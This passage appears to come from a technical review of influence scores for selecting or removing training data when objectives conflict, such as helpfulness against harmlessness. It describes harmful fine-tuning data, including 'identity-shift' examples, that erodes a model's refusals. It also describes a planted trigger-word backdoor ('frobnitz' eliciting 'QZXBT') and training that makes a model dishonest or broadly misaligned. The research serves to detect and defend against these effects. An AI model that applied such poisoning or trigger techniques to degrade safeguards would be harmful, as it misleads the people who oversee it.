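$$\max_j \left(A_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k \in T}A_{kj}\right).$$

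The BIDS rule scores an example by its largest gain over the set's average on any one validation item, ignoring harm to the others. Suppose there are two items, one for arithmetic and one for safety, and the set contains a single example with influence scores $(1, 0)$. A candidate at $(0.8, 0.9)$ helps both objectives, and its largest gain is 0.9. A second candidate at $(2.5, -3)$ gains 1.5 on arithmetic, so BIDS picks it despite the harm to safety. The average then becomes $(1.75, -1.5)$, which raises the first candidate's largest gain to 2.4, so BIDS picks that one next. This correction is slower in a large set, where a single example hardly changes the average. Developers who want to protect an objective could exclude every example that clearly harms it before they apply the rule.

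With 10% of the data, BIDS averaged 46.0 over the seven benchmarks, compared with 44.9 for random selection and 44.4 for LESS. Removing the step-by-step selection lowered the average to 45.6, and also removing the rescaling lowered it to 45.0. Both parts seem to contribute, though the differences are small.

The paper also reports that 15% of the data can beat the full dataset. The scores show what kind of victory this was:

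| Benchmark | BIDS, 15% of data | All data, one pass | All data, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 50.0 | 52.6 | 48.2 |
| MBPP (coding) | 53.0 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 64.4 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 64.7 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| GSM-Plus (mathematics) | 47.0 | 47.2 | 51.5 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 26.9 | 27.9 | 32.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 23.4 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
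| Average | 47.1 | 46.9 | 46.7 |

The BIDS model was trained for four passes through its selected data. Its higher average than the model trained for one pass through all the data comes from IFEval. Without that benchmark, the averages are 51.0 for BIDS and 51.8 for the full dataset. Training for four passes through all the data gave much better mathematics scores but worse reasoning scores. None of these models is a Pareto improvement on another, so the choice depends on how much each skill matters.

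*PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the validation objective instead of the selection rule. It uses pairs of wanted and unwanted answers, and gives a pair more weight if the model already prefers the wanted answer. A pair with a preference of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a preference of 0.1. The usual preference loss instead concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Lin and colleagues argue that strengthening an existing tendency is the most efficient use of a small amount of data.

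*PRISM* selected 5% of about 270,000 training examples for four models. Compared with random selection, it raised scores on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, by 4.3 to 9.2 points. On MMLU, it did worse than random selection for two of the four models.

A separate experiment removed training data to make models more honest. After training on mathematics data, a tenth of which contained deliberate mistakes, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave dishonest answers in 50.7% of cases. Removing examples with *PRISM* lowered this to 46.4%, while random removal gave 51.5%. When only 1% of the data contained mistakes, *PRISM* and random removal gave identical results. Each result comes from a single training run, and Lin and colleagues did not also test the repaired models' capabilities. The two experiments therefore show that the same method can select for either goal, but not how much selecting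 for one harms the other.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The labels in preference data can conflict. If one answer explains how to pick a lock and another refuses, a person judging helpfulness may choose the explanation, while a person judging harmlessness may choose the refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree for 53.8% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, a dataset with labels for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the labels disagreed for between 12% and 18% of pairs, depending on how many qualities they counted.

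Reward models disagree even more often. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared a model that scores helpfulness with one that scores harmlessness. The two models ranked pairs of answers the same way only about 26% of the time on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, another common preference dataset.

These figures measure judgments about answers, not the effects of training on them, so a pair with conflicting labels doesn't necessarily have conflicting influence. No published study appears to have computed influence scores for the same preference pairs on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

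There is some evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less in a model's parameters than in its training data. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each aim as a direction of change in the parameters. The two directions had a moderate positive cosine similarity, and strengthening both produced only a mild trade-off. Training for either aim may teach some of the same things, such as giving clear and relevant answers.

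Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of conflicting pairs by training on equal-sized datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs had conflicting labels. They varied the priority given to helpfulness and harmlessness across models and plotted the best combinations of the two that the models achieved. Results on both objectives got worse as the share of conflicting pairs increased. With 90% conflicting pairs, one of the two training methods barely improved on the original model.

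The mathematics of DPO helps to explain this. Let $u$ be the scaled margin by which the model has come to prefer answer 1 over answer 2 since training began. Suppose helpfulness favors answer 1 and has weight $w$, while harmlessness favors answer 2 and has weight $1-w$. The simplest combined loss is

$$-w\log\sigma(u) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-u),$$

and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u) - w$. At the start, $u = 0$ and $\sigma(u) = 0.5$. With equal weights the derivative is zero, so the pair teaches the model nothing and resists any change that other pairs cause. With $w = 0.8$, the pair pushes the model towards answer 1 until $\sigma(u)$ reaches 0.8.

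The choice of weights has the most effect on conflicting pairs, because when both labels favor the same answer, the loss pushes the model in the same direction whatever the weights. Consistent with this, Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that datasets with fewer conflicts generally gave developers a narrower range of models to choose from. Deleting every conflicting pair would improve the typical model but make it harder to produce an unusually cautious or helpful one.

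### Reward models trained on both aims

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part or both. The models trained on both parts often did worse than the specialists, which were trained on only one. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests.

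Those percentages make the interference look larger than it was. Even if all three models guessed at random, the mixed model would get half of such items right with two answer choices and a quarter with four. Average accuracy over the 17 helpfulness tests is easier to interpret, and it was 51.3% for the helpful specialists and 50.3% for the mixed models.

The larger losses came on tests with tempting wrong answers. On one of them, the harmless specialists were right 74% of the time, while the mixed models were right 21% of the time, about the same as the helpful specialists (23%). The models were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and larger models may be better able to meet both aims.

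### Agents trained on answers that are better in both ways

For an AI agent, which acts through software tools, refusing is often neither safe nor helpful. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used 144 simulated tasks, such as raising a patient's dose of medicine when the request doesn't give the new dose. A good agent looks up the records and asks for the new dose, but many models guessed. Plaut collected attempts from 27 models, had AI evaluators score each one from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness, and built preference pairs for DPO from the scores.

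Four models trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. When trained in the opposite order, they kept almost none of their helpfulness gains. Across all training setups, safer models were less helpful, and changes in one score accounted for 77% of the variation in changes in the other. Training for both aims together produced no clear Pareto improvement.

Conflicting labels cannot explain that last result. For joint training, Plaut kept only pairs in which the preferred attempt's average score was at least 2 points higher, so its safety and helpfulness scores together were at least 4 points higher. Neither score can differ by more than 3 points, so the preferred attempt always scored at least 1 point higher on both safety and helpfulness. The models still ended up on the same trade-off line.

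Removing conflicting labels may thus not be enough to remove a conflict between objectives. But relatively few pairs met the joint requirement, and Plaut notes that this shortage may explain the weak result. The helpfulness training may also have been ineffective in general, which would make safety look more persistent than it is.

### Comparing the remedies

Hu and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison between removing harmful examples and adding safety data to compensate for them. They fine-tuned the same model on conversation summaries mixed with one of three kinds of harmful data: direct answers to harmful requests, toxic conversations, or "identity-shift" examples, which weaken safety without obviously harmful text. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

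| Remedy | Direct answers | Toxic conversations | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Remove by influence score (GradShield) | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| Remove by content (Llama Guard) | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Add safety examples (SafeInstr) | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| Adjust the weights after training (Safe LoRA) | 99% | 18% | 62% |

Summarization scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 throughout. Adding safety examples worked best against the toxic conversations, which did the least damage. It worked nearly as well as removal against the identity-shift data but was almost useless against the direct answers. The content filter could recognize the direct answers, but it prevented less than a third of the effect of the identity-shift data.

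Adding a safety example at $(0, +3)$ cancels the harm from an arithmetic problem at $(+3, -3)$, at least to first order, and keeps the benefit to arithmetic that removing the problem would lose. These experiments could not show this advantage because the planted examples had no such benefit to keep, so the comparison is biased toward removal.

Lowering the weight of conflicting examples has the least evidence behind it, since none of the language-model experiments above tested it directly. To first order, halving the weight of 100 similar examples has the same effect as deleting 50 of them. Lowering weights is therefore most useful when deleting an example would remove the only instance of a skill from the training data.

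To remove the conflict itself, Li, Zhang and colleagues had language models write new answers to questions with conflicting labels, then criticize and revise their drafts. They kept a new answer only if the models' internal reward estimates were higher for it than for both original answers on every objective, then trained the models to prefer it to the originals. On BeaverTails, this raised the average helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 compared with other methods.

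The approach works only if a better answer exists and the models can identify it. The models that evaluated the new answers were trained on the same preference data, so they could miss the same flaws as the models that generated them. Rewritten solutions to arithmetic problems are easier to check. Developers can verify that they are still correct and then rescore them on both objectives.

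## Checking the scores by retraining

If a group of arithmetic problems helps arithmetic and harms safety, a model trained without the group should solve fewer arithmetic problems and refuse more dangerous requests. Developers can check both predictions by retraining, but they also need to know the effect of removing other examples instead.

### Four groups to remove

A test of a claimed conflict needs four removals, each followed by the same training procedure.

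| Group removed | What the removal tests |
|---|---|
| Flagged examples | Whether both objectives change as predicted |
| Random examples | Whether losing any data has the same effect |
| Examples with the largest gradients | Whether gradient size alone explains the result |
| Examples that a content classifier rates highest | Whether the text alone would have been enough to find them |

The groups should be the same size and, as far as possible, come from the same source datasets. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to choose 1,600 of 64,000 fine-tuning examples and replaced their answers with statements that the model could not help. OLMo2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.7% to 36.2%, but it fell further, to 35.5%, when they made the same change to random examples. Without the random group, the first drop could have been mistaken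 for evidence that the chosen examples were especially important for arithmetic.

Selecting examples by influence score and selecting them by content can produce different groups, even when both methods work. In *Under the Influence*, researchers trained small language models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern, to confirm that the models learned the pattern from those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores ranked the same sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern.

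Removing data also shortens training if the number of passes stays the same, as *LoRIF* points out. Removing groups of equal size cuts about the same number of steps, so developers can compare the results. To compare fairly with training on the full dataset, they can repeat some of the remaining examples to make up the missing steps.

### How many times to train

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* emphasizes that results vary between training runs, so each removal needs several runs with different seeds. If the standard deviation between runs is $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs each has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. When $s$ is 4 percentage points, the standard error is 3.3 points with three runs and 1.6 points with twelve. A difference of 5 points would exceed two standard errors with twelve runs but not with three.

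Developers can reduce this noise by using the same set of starting parameters and data orders for every group, which cancels some of the random variation. *LoRIF* deleted examples from a fixed order without reshuffling the rest. In one test, for each of ten test passages, it removed the 128 highest-ranked of 232,585 training examples and trained three models on the remainder. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 0.9 on average.

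A more thorough test removes many different groups and correlates the predicted changes with the measured ones. Noise in training makes the scores look less accurate than they are. With $R$ runs per group, Vary and colleagues give the relationship as

$$r_{\text{measured}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance between runs on the same data, divided by the variance in expected results between groups. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for a language model on a question-answering dataset. With one run per group, even perfect predictions would have a measured correlation of only 0.48 in the first case, compared with 0.92 in the second.

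Two objectives measured on the same model could also differ in this way. If the scores predict arithmetic results well and safety results badly, the reason may be that the safety results are noisier. Vary and colleagues show that two runs per group are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it.

### Stating the prediction in advance

Before retraining, developers should write down the groups, the test data, the number of runs and the result that would confirm the conflict. The test prompts should be new for both objectives. Let $A_F$ and $B_F$ be the average performance on objectives A and B after removing the flagged group, and $A_R$ and $B_R$ the averages after removing random groups. Higher is better for both objectives. If the flagged group helps A and harms B, the results should satisfy

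$$A_R - A_F > 2\,\text{SE}_A \quad\text{and}\quad B_F - B_R > 2\,\text{SE}_B,$$

where SE is the standard error of each difference. Performance should also be lower on A and higher on B than with the full dataset.

Suppose a model trained on all the data solves 60% of arithmetic problems and refuses 80% of dangerous requests. Retraining without random groups of examples gives 58% and 80%, and retraining without the flagged group gives 54% and 86%. If each standard error is 1.2 points, the differences between these two results are large enough to confirm the conflict. If removing the flagged group had given 57% and 86%, the experiment would have confirmed only the harm to safety. If removing the examples with the largest gradients also gives 54% and 86%, the conflict may be real, but developers did not need influence scores to find it.

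Even a clear result describes the group as a whole, not each example in it. Suppose half of the examples have true influence vectors of $(+3, 0)$ and the other half $(0, -3)$. Removing all of them lowers A and raises B, although no single example both helps A and harms B. To check for this, developers can split the group by whether each example scores more strongly on A or on B, then remove each part separately. If the individual examples conflict, each removal should change both objectives.

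### Removing bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues ran a large part of this protocol in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, published in September 2026. They studied emergent misalignment with three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples from each dataset. They asked the model 44 questions, most on other subjects, and sampled ten answers to each. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned.

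They also built the validation objective from these ratings. They weighted the gradient of each answer by its rating minus the average rating for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore counted in opposite directions, and features common to all the answers, such as being in English, largely cancelled out.

The researchers scored the training examples with EK-FAC and with gradient cosine. In their results, the "most influential" examples are those that push the model most strongly towards misaligned answers, so they have the most negative scores on alignment. For each removal, they trained 12 models, using four sets of starting parameters and three data orders. These are the results for career advice:

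| 20% removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Each run has 440 answers, so random variation in the answers alone could give the difference between two runs a standard error of up to 3.4 points. Averaging over 12 runs reduces this to about 1 point, although differences between training runs add more noise.

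Repeating examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference. Ranking examples by length or training loss did little or nothing to predict the effect of removing them. The researchers did not test removing a group chosen by gradient size, but gradient cosine, which divides by that size, worked nearly as well as EK-FAC.

Removing the two ends of the ranking doesn't test the scores of the examples in between. To test these, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal bins and trained separate models on each bin. Training on the least influential bin gave a misalignment rate about 20 points lower than training on a random 10% of the examples, and training on the most influential bin gave a rate about 20 points higher. The rate mostly increased from each bin to the next, so the scores carry some information across the whole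 ranking.

WildGuard, the content classifier in the table, rates whether requests and answers are harmful. It also ranked the bins in roughly the right order, but the differences between them were mostly smaller. Every training example was bad advice, so the researchers gave WildGuard an easier test on a dataset that was half good advice. WildGuard separated good from bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. The 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest therefore included less bad advice than the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful, but the bad advice it did include contributed more to the misalignment. Removing EK-FAC's 20% left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's.

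The main weakness is that the researchers computed the scores and tested the models on the same 44 questions. Computing the scores from only 22 of the questions gave very similar results, but those 22 were still part of the test. Better evidence comes from splitting the questions by subject into safety, everyday advice, and the model's personality and views. Scores computed from one subject also predicted misalignment on the other two.

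### The effect on a second objective

Fine-tuning on career advice also teaches a narrow task, giving bad career advice. Though undesirable, this task can stand in for any skill that a dataset teaches. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the 20% of examples with the least influence on broad misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers on career advice fell from about 95% to just under 80%. The examples that least harmed general alignment therefore also seem to have taught the task less well, as expected if the two objectives conflict.

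This falls short of the test above because the researchers did not score the examples for the narrow task, and they trained on 20% of the data instead of removing 20%. They also do not say whether a random 20% would have kept the rate near 95%. The least influential examples may be weaker examples of bad advice. One of them recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, while one of the most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random.

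Luo and colleagues measured two objectives more directly. They ranked 64,000 general fine-tuning examples by how much they should help OLMo2-7B refuse dangerous requests, then deleted the top 1,600. If those examples also made the model refuse too many harmless requests, deleting them should have lowered its score on WildJailbreak, a test with harmful requests, and raised its score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The results went against this prediction.

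| Change to 1,600 examples | WildJailbreak (harmful) | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Delete the most helpful for refusal | 0.784 | 0.472 |
| Delete random examples | 0.763 | 0.600 |
| Replace answers of the most helpful with refusals | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Replace random answers with refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 |

Deleting the selected examples left the WildJailbreak score higher and the XSTest score lower than random deletion did, which is the opposite of what would confirm a conflict. The large change in XSTest after random deletion suggests that these scores are noisy.

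Replacing the answers produced the expected trade-off, and both objectives changed much more than with random examples. This shows that the selected prompts are good for teaching refusal, but it doesn't show that their original answers caused a conflict, because the new answers have different gradients.

### Whether scores transfer between models

Retraining a large model several times for each group takes a lot of computing power, so developers may want to compute or test the scores on a smaller one. Small models can predict the effect of changing a whole dataset. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. The test losses of a model with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of a model with 760 million, although the small model used 175 times less computing power. An even smaller model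 was unreliable on two of the six tests, both of which involved answering factual questions.

The researchers also used small image classifiers to compute TRAK scores for a large one. On ImageNet, scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of at least 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the large model itself. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that scores from a model of a different size remain useful if the two models have similar architectures.

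The evidence for individual fine-tuning examples is weaker. Paulo and colleagues compared scores from OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. Most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 on the automotive data, and some correlations were negative on the other two datasets. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the disagreement between models.

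A conflict is harder to transfer than a single score because both signs have to stay the same. If scores are normally distributed around zero, about 60% of examples keep their sign on one objective at a rank correlation of 0.3, and about 71% do at 0.6. If the two objectives behave independently, only about 36% and 51% keep both signs. Examples with strong scores should keep their signs more often.

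Retraining gave similar results. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with another model's scores, the difference between removing the most and the least influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family did not clearly transfer better. Scores from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model produced half the difference that the 7-billion-parameter model's own scores did.

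Luo and colleagues compared the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking in four models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their most helpful examples and 49.5% of their most harmful ones, far more than the 2.5% expected by chance. But 12.5% to 15.2% of the most harmful examples for Gemma3-4B were among the most helpful for each of the other models. Even so, replacing the answers to examples chosen with OLMo2-1B usually changed the other models more than replacing the answers to randomly chosen examples.

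A small model can therefore narrow down the candidates, as it did for SafeTulu. Developers should still rescore the flagged examples with the model they plan to train and confirm the conflict by retraining that model.

### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are answers that the model generates, called rollouts. In October 2026, Nautiyal released BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for influence scores in this setting. The experiments plant a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so the correct result is known. The model should learn to include "QZXBT" in its answer when a prompt contains the nonsense word "frobnitz".

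Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model on ten examples of this behaviour, then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts earned a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A good attribution method should identify the rollouts that received this bonus.

An earlier, closely matched experiment had confirmed that the rewarded rollouts cause the behaviour. Retraining without them lowered the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect. There were only 20 test prompts, so the smallest drop is a change in three answers.

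Nautiyal then ranked the rollouts in the main experiment. The table shows what share of the top k rollouts had received the bonus, where k is the true number of rewarded rollouts.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
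| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |

Ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about "QZXBT", beat all of the targeted methods in two of the three seeds, although the targeted methods look successful compared with random ranking.

The reason lies in how GRPO turns rewards into updates. The model generates a group of four rollouts for each prompt, and GRPO gives rollout $i$ the weight

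$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{standard deviation of } r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the group's average. If all four rewards are 1, every weight is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. If a bonus of 8 raises one reward to 9, the weights become about $+1.7$ for that rollout and $-0.6$ for each of the others. The bonus therefore creates large gradients wherever it applies, whatever behaviour it rewards.

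The test also stored only one gradient for all the rollouts in a training step, so no method could distinguish between rollouts from the same step. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance.

### Fluency and unstable results

To distinguish between rollouts within a step, Nautiyal generated new ones from a saved model and computed a gradient for each. Nautiyal then tested whether each method ranked rollouts with "QZXBT" above those without it from the same group. By this stage, 82% to 93% of the rollouts contained the word, so the model gave a low probability to rollouts without it. As a result, fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, predicted which rollouts contained the word at least as well as every gradient method. In seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and the best gradient cosine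 0.669.

After correcting for fluency, the results depended on the seed:

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Nautiyal had decided in advance that the cosine had to beat both chance (an AUC of 0.5) and gradient size, with a confidence interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met this standard. Seed 1 came closest, but its interval was 0.152 wide. When Nautiyal generated another set of rollouts from the same seed 1 model, the cosine's AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly different from chance, so someone who ran the experiment only once could have reported either a success or a failure.

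### Building the target where the behaviour occurs

One target did match better than the other in all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens in the model's answers with a target taken from "QZXBT" where it naturally occurred in other answers, and the cosines were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. With a target taken from "QZXBT" pasted at the start of a reply, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111, so in seed 2 this target pointed clearly in the wrong direction.

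The two targets differ because a token's gradient depends on the model's internal activations at that position, which depend on the preceding text. Making "QZXBT" more likely as the first word of a reply requires different parameter changes from making it more likely in the middle of a sentence. Similarly, if a model usually explains a risk before it declines, a target that measures only the probability of "Sorry" as the first word may give a training example a safety score with the wrong sign. Developers can avoid this by sampling the model's answers and computing the target from the tokens where it refuses or complies.

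They should also check that the stored gradients cover the relevant parameters. An early version of BehaviorTrace stored gradients for only the first 65,536 parameters, which did not include those for the trigger words, so its scores were meaningless.

BehaviorTrace is a small study that uses one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one training algorithm, three seeds and one planted word. It takes all the separate rollout gradients from a single point in training. The results are a good reason to run these checks elsewhere, but they do not show how often influence scores fail in reinforcement learning.

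### Supervised groups and single rollouts

The bad-advice and BehaviorTrace results are compatible because scores can rank individual examples poorly and still select a useful group. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects of examples, and both are normally distributed. The scores will then put a random pair of examples in the right order only 60% of the time. But the 20% of examples with the highest scores will have true effects that average 0.42 standard deviations above the mean. In a group of 1,180 examples, the number removed each time from the bad-advice data, these advantages add up to roughly 15 times the typical variation between random groups.

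An accuracy of 60% on pairs is close to the gradient cosine's AUC in Nautiyal's two better seeds. A score that accurate could support a claim about a large group of rollouts, but not a claim that a particular rollout taught the behaviour.

The kind of training also matters. Removing examples from a supervised dataset leaves the other examples unchanged, but removing a rollout in reinforcement learning changes the model, which then generates different rollouts. The influence formula doesn't account for this. In GRPO, gradient size also depends on the variation in rewards. Luo and colleagues found that, in supervised fine-tuning, replacing the answers to examples had larger and more lasting effects when the examples were chosen by EK-FAC rather than by gradient size.

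Removing a large group of supervised examples does not always work. Luo and colleagues found no consistent effect even when they removed 3,200 examples. Those were only 5% of a broad dataset, and many of the remaining examples may teach the same behaviour. In the bad-advice experiments, every example taught similar behaviour, and the researchers removed a fifth of them.

Nautiyal's retraining test shows that removing a group of rollouts can weaken a behaviour in reinforcement learning. However, Nautiyal used knowledge of which rollouts had earned the bonus to choose that group. To test the scores themselves, researchers would need to retrain once without the highest-scoring rollouts and once without those with the largest gradients, then compare the results.

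## What influence scores cannot show about model behaviour

If a model has a single best setting of its parameters and was trained until it reached that setting, the derivation of influence scores supports reading a score of −3 on safety to mean that the model would refuse more dangerous requests had it never seen the example. People often read scores this way, but neural networks rarely meet these conditions. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) works out what the score estimates for neural networks instead.

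### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. Bae and colleagues show that the influence formula approximates a move from $\theta_s$ to the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\theta_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2.$$

They call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The middle term rewards a higher loss on the example $z$, and the last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to its current outputs. If $y$ is the new output on example $i$, $y_s$ the current output and $\ell_i$ the loss as a function of the output, then

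$$D_i = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y_s) - \nabla \ell_i(y_s)^{\top}(y - y_s).$$

This is zero when the output has not changed. Subtracting the slope removes any benefit from fitting the labels better, so for the usual losses the first term amounts to training the model on its own predictions.

The PBRF therefore describes what else would change if someone took the finished model and made it worse at one example while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. Leave-one-out retraining instead produces a model that never learned from the example.

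The one-parameter model shows how much the answers can differ. Its 100 training numbers average 4, and one of them is 7. Suppose training starts with the parameter at 0 and stops early, at 3. Continuing to the minimum without the 7 raises the parameter by 0.97, almost entirely because training is complete. Restarting from 0 without the 7 and stopping after the same number of steps leaves it about 0.02 below 3. The PBRF with $\lambda = 0$ and the influence formula both give a decrease of 0.04.

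Bae and colleagues divide the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three come from asking a different question: starting from the trained model, staying close to it, and using a model that has not finished training. The other two are real errors, from the straight-line approximation and from the approximate inverse Hessian. The first three dominated in every neural network they tested. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and correlated the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of measured change. These are the results for handwritten digits:

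| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The paper by Bae and colleagues was partly a reply to Basu, Pope and Feizi, who concluded in 2020 that influence scores in deep networks were "fragile" because their accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the weight decay and the test example. Bae and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay brought the scores closer to the results of retraining, but found no strong relationship with depth.

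The low correlations in the first two columns are weaker evidence against the scores than they appear. With only 20 removals, unrelated quantities would give a correlation beyond ±0.44 about 5% of the time. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, which shares an author with the PBRF paper, attributes much of the poor agreement to random variation between training runs. The scores could therefore predict the average effect of removal and still show low correlations in this test.

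### How long the predictions hold

Even an accurate prediction can stop holding as training continues. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, compared two training runs that are identical except for a small change $\epsilon$ in the weight of some examples. If $S$ is the sum of all the step sizes so far, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

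$$C\,\epsilon\,S\left(1 + e^{2AS}\right),$$

where $C$ and $A$ are constants that depend on the loss. An upper limit that grows exponentially might be far too pessimistic, but the measured distance also grew exponentially in both networks they tested. The influence formula assumes that a small change in weight causes a proportionately small change in parameters, so it eventually fails.

To see when, they took a saved model, slightly reduced the weight of one training example and continued training with the same batches in the same order. They did this for 32 training examples and measured the loss on 16 test examples after each step. For BERT, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps. The correlation then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For an image classifier,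 the correlation was never high and also declined.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores predict the effects of a short period of further training, and suggest using them for that purpose. When BERT misclassified a sentence, they relabeled the 50 training examples that most supported the mistake and trained on them for up to 50 steps. This corrected mistakes much more reliably than relabeling random examples from the same class. For an image classifier, the advantage was only about 2%.

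*Distributional Training Data Attribution* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that, under certain conditions, the exact sensitivity of a training run to an example's weight converges to the influence formula, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. In a small regression network, the two were about 90% correlated late in training. But the proof assumes that the sensitivity stays bounded, and the exponential growth in BERT casts doubt on that assumption. The 90% correlation is also between two predictions, so it doesn't test either of them against a retrained model.

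Later retraining experiments are more encouraging, because the scores had some success in predicting their results, both in the tests of ASTRA and in the bad-advice experiments. These experiments changed large parts of the data and averaged the results over several runs. A plausible explanation is that individual training runs diverge unpredictably, but their average still shifts in the predicted direction.

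### Why scores do not add up

Adding up the scores of 100 high-scoring examples does not show that together they cause the effect. Two identical examples can illustrate why. Let $\theta$ measure how well a model has learned a method that appears only in these two examples. The loss on each copy is $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$, and training minimises the sum of the two losses plus a small penalty, $0.05\,\theta^2$.

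| Copies removed | Trained value of $\theta$ | Actual fall | Fall predicted by adding scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | – | – |
| One | 0.909 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Both | 0 | 0.952 | 0.045 |

Removing one of the two copies of an example changes almost nothing because the other remains, so adding their scores underestimates their joint effect by a factor of 21. However, adding one copy to a dataset that has neither produces 95% of the joint effect. Both results are correct, so "this example causes the behaviour" has no clear meaning unless we specify what else is in the data.

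Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived a general formula for duplicates in a linear classifier. The effect of removing $k$ copies on a test prediction is approximately

$$\frac{\text{sum of the predicted effects}}{1 - k h},$$

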